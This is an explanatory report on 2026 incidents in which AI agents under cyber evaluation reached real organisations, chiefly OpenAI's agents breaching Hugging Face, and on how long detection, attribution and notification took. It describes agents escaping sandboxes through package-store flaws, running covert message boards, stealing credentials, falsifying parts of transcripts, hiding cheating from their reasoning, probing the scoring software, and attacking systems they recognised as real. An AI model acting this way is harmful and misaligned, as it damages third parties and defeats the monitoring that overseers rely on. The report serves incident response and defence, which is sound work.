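# Who notices first when a frontier AI agent misbehaves on someone else's servers

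## How a lab's agent ends up on another organisation's servers, and who could see it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes some reasoning and a command, software runs the command on a computer and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of turns, without a person directing each step. The tools can be ordinary. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a test environment in which agents had a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages. With those and a network connection, an agent can do much of what a person at a keyboard can do, including breaking into other people's computers.

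In 2026, while AI laboratories and outside testers were measuring agents' hacking ability, several agents broke into, or tried to break into, the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. One organisation noticed within days, but others found out only when the model's developer contacted them. How soon anyone notices depends on how the agent got out and who holds which records.

### Why developers test hacking ability with the filters off

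Before releasing a model, developers want to know how much it could help a criminal and what protections it needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and told to break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. A cyber range is a larger version that uses a realistic simulated network. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym when its agents reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In ExploitGym, the agent is given a known weakness in a program and must produce a working attack.

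Publicly sold models come with classifiers, which are filters that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Testers switch these off to measure what the model itself can do, because a test with them on would largely measure the classifiers. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public products, but they kept their safety training.

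Switching off the safeguards also makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because some of them raise alarms. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. The mode was not running during the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in a sample of the runs.

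That leaves the sandbox, a computing environment that should keep an agent's actions away from outside systems. A container or virtual machine separates the agent from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary limits which addresses it can reach. The boundary usually lets some traffic through, because agents need software to work with. OpenAI's environment had an internal package store so that agents could install programs without contacting the public internet, but the store itself could fetch things from outside. Any service that an agent can reach, and that can reach the internet, is a possible way out.

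### Three routes to the outside

The first route is breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI's agents did this through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the program that served as the package store. One of their methods was server-side request forgery, in which an agent that cannot open an outside address sends a permitted service a request that makes the service open it instead. To outsiders, the traffic then appears to come from the package store. A breakout leaves traces inside the lab before anything happens elsewhere, such as odd requests or unexplained administrator accounts, so the developer has a chance to catch it early.

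An agent can also reach another organisation's servers through internet access that somebody left available by mistake. In the Anthropic cases, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines it was using did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers. The agent breaks no boundary in these cases, so it can't trigger a boundary alarm. The testers think the environment is sealed and have little reason to look at outgoing traffic. The model, which has been told the same thing, treats real systems as part of the exercise. Confusion was especially easy in one scenario because the fictional company's name matched a real web domain. OpenAI (2026) described the same kind of mix-up at Irregular in a post on tests that other organisations ran with its models.

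Testers sometimes give agents internet access on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so, according to its *Incident Report*, so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Instructions are then the main limit on the agent. OpenAI reported that AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet. AISI also ran its agents in virtual machines, which separated them from the institute's own systems but did not protect anyone outside.

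People disagree about whether giving models internet access during tests is worth the risk. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the argument for it, which is that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can miss what a model would do in their hands. AISI had accepted the same trade-off for earlier models, but conceded that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now wants testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

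Agents can reach the same company by more than one route. Weeks before the breakout, other OpenAI agents wrote files to Hugging Face through a web service that some workloads had permission to use.

### Who can see what

A developer that runs its own test has the best view. It holds the transcripts, which contain the agent's commands, their results and the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). A transcript can show what an agent is about to do, which no log on a victim's server can. OpenAI estimated that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, and it had expanded the monitor after learning what to look for. The developer can also watch outgoing traffic and account use on its own network.

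Transcripts also have weaknesses. In July 2026 AISI reported that models which cheated on its tests often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a research group, read transcripts from the OpenAI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors read. The volume of material is also a problem. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

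Even a perfect transcript contains only what the victim's server sent back, not the victim's own records, so the developer cannot tell from it whether anyone there has noticed. When somebody else runs the test, the developer may depend on that tester to learn of an incident. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI's own alarm.

An outside evaluator can have transcripts and the test environment's network logs, and it knows which targets belong to the scenario. But real incidents are hard to pick out because the permitted behaviour already looks like an attack. Irregular wrote that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate hacking in its tests, while real incidents turned up in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that caught every real incident and wrongly flagged just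 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident.

This is a weaker explanation for tests that should have no internet access. In those tests, any connection to a public address is a fault, whether or not it is hostile, and a simple check on outgoing traffic would find it. Anthropic accepted this when it listed checking the internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. Irregular's needle-in-a-haystack problem is much harder where internet access is deliberate, because the monitor then has to tell a tool download from an intrusion.

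An agent usually reaches its target through a cloud host, a code host such as GitHub, a package registry or a network operator. These intermediaries see account activity such as sign-ups, uploads, logins and traffic volumes, and can act on it without knowing who is responsible. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models had published. But a malicious package does not show which lab it came from, and each intermediary sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's agents passed some requests through a public web-testing service and then a screenshot service, and neither could see the full route. Outsiders who want an intermediary to act can write to its abuse contact, the published address for complaints about traffic from a network or service.

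The affected organisation has its server logs, which can be very detailed and record logins, commands, database queries and the addresses they came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 logged events. The company worked out that an autonomous agent was behind the intrusion, but could not tell which model the agent used. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI identified the model five days later.

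Records from the lab and the affected organisation are much more useful together. An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as a hostname, account name or file hash, that others can search for in their own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through credentials, a hostname and an account that appeared in both. Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff and an AI-assisted detection system, so it is not a typical victim. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

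A bystander may have only a public page or a strange message to go on. In the AISI case, the maintainer of an open-source project refused a malicious code change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Both made good decisions without access to logs or transcripts. A bystander cannot easily find out whether a stranger making an odd request is a person, a criminal's bot or a government test. AISI was led to its own agents by an alarm from its traffic monitoring.

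Public authorities mostly see what others send them. Incident reports usually go to a CSIRT, a computer security incident response team, which coordinates the response for a company, sector or country. An authority can be late to receive information. For example, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, passed on what OpenAI had already published. Police also depend on reports, and Hugging Face sent them one. An authority that hears from several victims could in principle spot a pattern that each of them misses. AISI is also a public body, but it got its information by running the test.

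### Measuring the delays

Six moments in an incident are worth dating. The first unauthorised action is the first thing an agent does on an outside system without the owner's permission. Detection comes when somebody recognises the activity as an incident. An alert alone is not enough, because staff can look into it and let the test carry on, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. Attribution comes when somebody knows whose agent was responsible, and notice comes when a party that knows of the incident tells the victim. Containment comes when the agent can do no further harm, which may require the tester to stop the runs and the victim to fix the vulnerability and replace stolen passwords. Public disclosure lets everyone else start searching their own logs.

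These moments need not come in that order. Hugging Face published its account before anybody had established whose agent it was.

Detection latency is the time from the first unauthorised action to detection. Attribution latency is the time from detection to attribution. Notification latency is the time from when a party knows of the incident to when it tells the affected organisation. The timeline below is invented, as are the parcel company and the laboratory in it.

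| Time (invented) | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | A laboratory's test agent logs in to a parcel company's server with a leaked password | First unauthorised action |
| Day 1, 15:00 | The test run reaches its time limit and the agent stops; the password still works | |
| Day 4, 09:00 | An administrator at the company finds strange database queries and declares a break-in | Detection |
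| Day 4, 12:00 | The company changes its passwords and closes the hole | Containment |
| Day 4, 15:00 | The company writes to the abuse contact of the cloud host that the traffic came from | |
| Day 9, 09:00 | The host forwards the complaint, and the laboratory finds the company's hostname in its transcripts | Attribution |
| Day 10, 09:00 | The laboratory calls the company | Notice to the victim |
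| Day 20, 09:00 | The laboratory publishes a report | Public disclosure |

Detection latency here is three days, attribution latency five days and notification latency one day. The last figure makes the laboratory look better than it should, because it counts only the time after the laboratory learned about the incident. The company waited six days to find out who had broken in, and for most of that time its complaint sat with the cloud host. A single "response time" would not show where the delay arose.

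An older security industry measure, dwell time, is how long an intruder was present before being detected. It fits people who stay in a network for weeks better than it fits test agents, because an agent's run can end on its own long before anyone looks. In the invented case, the agent was active for six hours and the break-in went unnoticed for three days.

Suppose instead that the company never notices, and the laboratory finds the login on day 90 through a retrospective log review, a search of stored transcripts or network logs for incidents missed at the time. Detection latency is now 89 days. Attribution is immediate because the laboratory is reading its own agent's transcript, but it may not know who the victim is or have a working way to reach them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it was still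 trying to reach one of the three organisations, so the notification delay for that organisation was still growing.

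## Incident reports from both sides: OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dated accounts of the July 2026 break-in, so most of its delays are easy to work out, some to the minute. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August, with a table of events in UTC from April to 20 July.

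Hugging Face noticed the break-in. OpenAI noticed a separate compromise of its own network six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face, and discovered the break-in by investigating that compromise.

### Two warnings before the break-in

The trouble began at Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. In the Axios report *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

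At 20:15 UTC on Friday 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator's token. By 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research network. In a port sweep, a program tries many network connections to see which services answer, often to prepare for a break-in.

The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

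OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. A port sweep is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because such tests are partly meant to involve scanning for open services. It is harder to see why the use of the package store as a stepping stone worried no one, since the store was never a target in the exercise. The responders also seem to have missed the two new administrator accounts, because OpenAI describes finding evidence of an unauthorised account only in July. The agents kept their access, and by 29 June they were running commands on the server through plugins they had installed.

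The agents' traffic exposed them a week after the first alert, when their heavy use of Artifactory took it down late on 4 July. According to OpenAI's narrative, a monitoring alert brought in the responders on 5 July, but according to its table, they noticed odd activity while restoring the server. The outage came first in both versions. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, almost nine days after the agents had taken the administrator token.

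OpenAI acted much more firmly this time. It took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. It blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that afternoon.

But OpenAI treated this more as a broken server than as a problem with its agents. It concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, although responders had described the board in June. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The unreleased research model that did most of the later damage had been in training while the old message board and the route to the internet were both open, and rebuilding the server could not undo what it had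 learned from them.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. If staff paged by a serious alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that something unintended was happening.

### Five days in July

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt server, their first internet access after the rebuild. OpenAI's summary dates the start of the incident to this access, but its table shows agents relaying requests to the outside through Artifactory before the rebuild, on 26 May and 4 June. The next security alert in OpenAI's account after the rebuild was on 19 July.

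Later on 8 July, agents worked out how to leave messages in directory names, and this grew into a new message board. According to METR, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in it over the next five days, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers online. METR found a slightly different motive. The agents could already generate the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained them, so they mainly wanted to learn how that software worked. In both accounts, the agents expected to find something useful at Hugging Face, which hosts many test datasets.

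On 9 July, agents first took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

At 04:35 on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers, called workers, open uploaded datasets and return their contents. At 04:38 a worker opened the dataset and returned the worker's own configuration, including secret credentials. This is the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine, and the best point from which to measure how long detection took. By 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' message board.

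For another eleven and a half hours, the agents could make workers disclose information but had not yet run commands on them. They first ran commands at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 production servers. Early on 13 July, they copied private source code.

The compromised workers got their commands through Hugging Face's own platform rather than by connecting back to OpenAI's network. Every five seconds, they fetched a command file from a dataset that anyone could have opened at the time, and they uploaded the results to the same place. Defenders can search for regular requests like these, although a platform that serves datasets worldwide receives many regular requests.

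It is not entirely clear how the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped together early on 12 July but does not know why. Others were still active at Hugging Face on 13 July. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion, so it did nothing to end it.

### How Hugging Face noticed

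Hugging Face collects activity logs from its servers and uses software to flag anything unusual in them. Most of the flagged activity is harmless, so a language model sorts through the results. Hugging Face credits this system with the discovery and says a correlation between signals exposed the break-in.

In its notice of Thursday 16 July, the company dated its recognition of the attack only to "earlier this week", which means 13 July at the earliest if the week starts on Monday. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dated the intrusion to 11 to 13 July, so the company probably recognised the attack on the 13th or shortly afterwards. Detection therefore took at least 43 hours and less than six days from the first leak.

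The agents were most active over the weekend, when the fewest people were likely to be at work. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), noze's summary of the timeline, puts 7,677 of them on the Saturday and 3,892 on the Sunday, about two-thirds of the total. Hugging Face had much less chance of seeing the 4,914 actions of the first two days, because they came before the first confirmed leak from its own servers.

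The attack was hard to spot despite the volume of activity. Security systems grade their alerts and page the person on call only for those above some threshold. SANS, a security training organisation, writes that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, staff had to connect "thousands of low-signal events" from several systems while the agents kept trying new paths, and the attempts that worked were hidden among thousands that failed.

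It is less clear what happened after the system connected the signals. It may have done so over the weekend but rated the result too low to page anyone. Hugging Face's list of repairs lends this some support. The company says it has improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which it probably would not list as an improvement if weekend paging had already worked.

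The sentence fits more than one failure, though. The system may have graded the alert too low, or it may have graded it correctly but reached nobody until Monday. The first would be a problem of judgement, which a faster pager would not solve, while the second would be a problem of staffing or routing. SANS's account concerns individual probes, so it doesn't settle which happened.

After Hugging Face learned of the break-in, it used AI agents to reconstruct what the intruders had done. This took hours, and the company says it would normally take days. It had to run a model on its own machines because hosted commercial models refused to help. The company made a good guess that the intruding agent was built on software for security research. It was further off about the model, suggesting either a commercial one that had been tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one without restrictions.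 It did not consider that a laboratory might be testing an unreleased model.

OpenAI read Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, but the notice contained no hostnames, account names or other indicators of compromise. Hugging Face had found at least two that would have been useful to OpenAI, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account that the agents had used for storage. If it had published them, OpenAI could have searched its own records the same day. But publishing such details early can tip off an attacker, and the storage account belonged to somebody who had merely leaked a password. Sharing them privately with the AI laboratories would have avoided most of these problems, but Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect a laboratory unless it recognised the hostname, and neither company has said whether Hugging Face did.

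### An alert about something else

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the notice, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Neither company knew that they both had records of the same break-in. OpenAI already knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its servers earlier that month. In hindsight, a notice about an autonomous agent built on security-research software should have prompted somebody to check the test logs, but OpenAI describes no such check before 19 July.

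On Sunday 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the accounts that its research Artifactory servers used. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise, and that at first nobody saw a connection. The alert therefore does not show that OpenAI could detect its agents attacking somebody else. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, there would have been no alert, and the discovery might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the hostname.

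The first compromise made the second easier. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator tokens. Nobody noticed the intrusion or cleaned up after it, and six days later, agents running a different unreleased model found that key material in the server's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again.

Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's narrative has this happening "shortly after" they had investigated the alert. A lot happened in the meantime:

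| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, among them credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of an underlying server |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory |
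| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent solves its assigned test problem |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin to stop the runs |

If somebody had been able to stop the runs as soon as the alert came, they could have prevented much of this. OpenAI has said it is building tools to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests that stopping the runs was slow partly for technical reasons. Responders deleted the administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after the agent had created it. They removed 22 administrator accounts in all that night and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

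All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends. OpenAI does not say that weekend staffing affected its response, and three dates are too few to show that it did. But the agents kept running through the weekend, and Hugging Face's improvement to its paging also concerns weekend response.

### A request to cancel credentials that no longer worked

Routine cleanup led to the connection. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files, including credentials for Hugging Face, in an account on an outside platform it calls "Organization 1". On Monday 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

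Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, presents this as the moment when OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI is more careful in its report, where it treats the matching credentials as making it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The case became much stronger because Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account.

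The strongest of these clues is the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. The shared storage account is weaker evidence, since its password had leaked. The Hugging Face credentials are weaker still, because agents had found some of them in public, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too.

The companies could compare what they knew without a special procedure, but they needed a reason to discuss specifics. When they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking about its own data, which didn't give them a reason. By their conversation on 20 July, OpenAI had a list of credentials to discuss.

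Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, but OpenAI does not say whether the others still worked. If any did, Hugging Face learned from OpenAI about stolen credentials that its own investigation had missed.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection that day and announced it publicly on 21 July. It took several more days to shut down the models. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

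### The delays worked out

The table below uses OpenAI's timestamps where it gives them. Where an event has a date but no hour, the interval is approximate.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take an administrator token, 26 June 20:15 | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July 19:50 | 8 days 23 h 35 min |
| The rebuilt package store goes online, 6 July 01:16 | Agents reach the internet through it, 8 July 00:06 | 1 day 22 h 50 min |
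| Agents reach the internet, 8 July 00:06 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | 11 days 11 h 57 min |
| Agents run code in the Modal customer's application, 9 July 08:30 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | 10 days 3 h 33 min |
| First leak from a Hugging Face worker, 11 July 04:38 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, 13 to 16 July | About 2 to 6 days |
| First leak from a Hugging Face worker, 11 July 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | 8 days 7 h 25 min |
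| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | The companies match their evidence, 20 July | About 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | Half a day to a day and a half |

The notification latency in the last row is short because OpenAI warned Hugging Face within about a day of learning that something was wrong. By then, Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, closed the holes and told the public, so the warning helped explain the attack but came too late to help stop it.

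The intervals also depend heavily on which event they are measured from. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first confirmed leak at Hugging Face and 22 days after the port-sweep alert of 27 June. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) describes the agents' misuse of Hugging Face accounts in May, which came to light later. Measuring from that misuse would add more than six weeks.

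### Dates that do not agree

The sources give three dates for the first contact between the companies. OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk lists it under 16 July, together with Hugging Face's notice. Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation, reported that the companies did not speak about the breach until on or around 20 July.

The difference between the first two dates may be trivial, since late afternoon on 16 July in San Francisco is already 17 July in UTC. Willison may also have grouped the contact with the notice that prompted it. OpenAI's written report is the better source because it came later and gives the date explicitly. The 20 July date probably refers to the first conversation in which either side knew that OpenAI's agents might be involved. Reuters's sources may not have heard about a customer enquiry, or may not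 have thought it counted as contact.

If first contact is dated to 20 July, the two companies did not talk for nine days after the breach began. The 17 July date is more troubling for anyone who hopes that opening a line of communication will be enough, because it means the companies talked one day after the notice and the conversation revealed nothing.

Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, relays Reuters's report that OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its notice. OpenAI says the alert came on the 19th and the first evidence of a link on the 20th. The dates are close, but the accounts differ on what led to the discovery. In Reuters's account, staff may have gone looking because of the notice, whereas OpenAI says a monitoring tool's alert led to the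 discovery. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters story but didn't identify them, so it's unclear whether this was one.

Neither OpenAI's report nor the Reuters passage that Paganini quotes mentions the FBI contacting OpenAI. Paganini writes that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", which could suggest that the FBI tipped OpenAI off, but the Reuters passage establishes only that somebody had alerted the FBI, and Hugging Face had contained the threat, well before OpenAI noticed. This fits Hugging Face's notice, which mentions reports to law enforcement agencies without naming them. Law enforcement therefore had a report at least three days before OpenAI's alert.

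Reuters understated the delay before OpenAI's realisation. Its sources said the realisation came at least a week after the first troubling behaviour. Digi.no (2026), a Norwegian technology site that carried the story, dates the attempted breakout to around 9 July. OpenAI's later report dates the first signs to May and the first security alert to 27 June, more than three weeks before the realisation.

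### The other organisations involved

OpenAI told JFrog first, on 6 July, ten days before the public notice, because JFrog made the faulty software. The agents had broken into a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran, so JFrog's own services were not involved. That first report covered only the flaw from June. The agents used other flaws after the rebuild, and OpenAI reported those later. By 28 July, JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with reporting eight separate vulnerabilities, as Willison noted in another post. Other companies that run Artifactory needed those fixes too.

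The agents took over the Modal customer's application on 9 July, two days before anything leaked from Hugging Face. If the owner had noticed, they could have given the first outside warning, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that they noticed. OpenAI identified the customer during its investigation but gives no date for telling either the customer or Modal. Modal has since confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", but this covers only Modal's own systems, and the agents did take control of the customer's container. By the end of July, TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) had relayed a Reuters report that the agents had used the application as a launchpad and had compromised accounts on four services.

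Even less is known about Organization 1, the platform where agents stored files. On the evening of 9 July, agents found the password of one of its users in an archive of leaked text, and 45 minutes later they were uploading files to the account. They used it until 13 July. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of harm to the platform beyond the misuse of that account. OpenAI preserved and removed the files during its response, which may have required the platform's help. It does not say when it told the platform, or whether anybody told the user.

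The owners of the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens are in a similar position. In its notice, Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly and advised users to replace their access tokens. Anyone who did so was protected, even if they never learned that an OpenAI agent had used their account.

Of the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered or used in July, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion on its own. It was also the one the agents attacked most heavily. The Modal customer and the user of Organization 1 had much less activity to notice and were apparently much less equipped to notice it.

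### How much the published accounts can establish

OpenAI's table covers what machines did in much more detail than what people did. It has dozens of entries dated to the minute, most of them actions by agents that would have left a record on some server. The port-sweep alert of 27 June appears only in the narrative, without an hour. The customer enquiry of 17 July and the conversation of 20 July have no hour either. OpenAI gives the minute when an agent stole a key, but does not say how long the on-call staff looked at the June alert, who else they told or what they thought was happening.

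OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes for responding to this kind of incident, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and assisting its lawyers, at a time when state attorneys general were already asking questions. That doesn't make the report wrong, and much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI, which is a reason to believe those parts. But OpenAI chose what to include about its own staff, so outside checks would be most useful there.

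METR and Redwood Research did not set out to provide those checks, and did not provide them. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, studying how the agents behaved and why. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. Their work is good evidence for what agents wrote to one another on the message board, but it is no evidence for why staff let the June run continue or why stopping the July runs took five and a half hours.

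The terms of the work also limit it, though METR is open about them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR says the redactions took out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. At first, METR did not have all the relevant transcripts. After it pointed this out, OpenAI provided a fuller set for the third visit, but a small part of the agents' activity was still missing.

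Hugging Face's records offer a better test of OpenAI's chronology because OpenAI did not produce them. The two accounts agree on the main points: Wolf's dates of 11 to 13 July match OpenAI's, and the same hostname, credentials and storage account appear in both. They match less closely at the beginning. Hugging Face's replay starts at 02:28 on 9 July, with the agents confined to a third party's sandbox, while OpenAI says they first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30, six hours later. The replay may include earlier probing that OpenAI left out of its table. The Modal customer's logs could settle the question, but that customer has not published an account.

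## Searches of old logs: incidents found after the fact

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days. People discovered several other 2026 incidents only when they searched old records, sometimes months later.

Reviewers searching old logs first choose which models, tests and months to cover. If a test was supposed to be offline, software can flag any connection to a public address. If the test allowed internet access, the reviewers may have to ask an AI model to read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. People then read the flagged transcripts, decide whether the agent did anything to a real system, and try to identify that system's owner.

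A review can miss incidents at every step. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the AI readers METR's investigators used on the July transcripts sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. A review also can't find incidents in records that nobody chose to search.

### Anthropic's review

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar. The search eventually covered 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On the first day, Anthropic found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic does not explain how it searched, but software probably did most of the sorting, since spending one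 minute on each run would take a person 2,350 hours.

The earliest incidents dated from April, roughly 12 to 16 weeks before the search. The evidence had been in the transcripts all that time, and Anthropic took about a day to find it, so almost all of the delay came from nobody looking. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular, its testing contractor, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

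The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a company whose web domain matched the name of a fictional target. In four runs, the model took credentials from the real company, got into a database and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A monitor reading the transcripts live could therefore have caught an explicit statement that the system was real.

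In another case, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and by SQL injection, which means entering database commands where the application expects ordinary text. The model stopped after working out that the server belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, but it alerted nobody, and Anthropic learned of the break-in only from its July search.

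Anthropic sent notices to the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The agents had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no password. Organisations with such weak security are probably less likely than most to watch their logs closely, so the easiest targets may also be the least likely to notice an intrusion.

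### A package that PyPI removed within about an hour

The remaining case involved the Python registry PyPI. Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. The model created a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It first tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, but could not find the money for it, and then found a free email provider that did not ask for a number.

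The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. A registry can judge a package by what it contains or does, so PyPI could act without knowing that an AI laboratory was involved. The removal limited the damage long before Anthropic knew of any, but it could not recover credentials that the code had already stolen, and it did not alert Anthropic that a test had gone wrong. Anthropic later sent PyPI the indicators of compromise and also notified the security company, but its account does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

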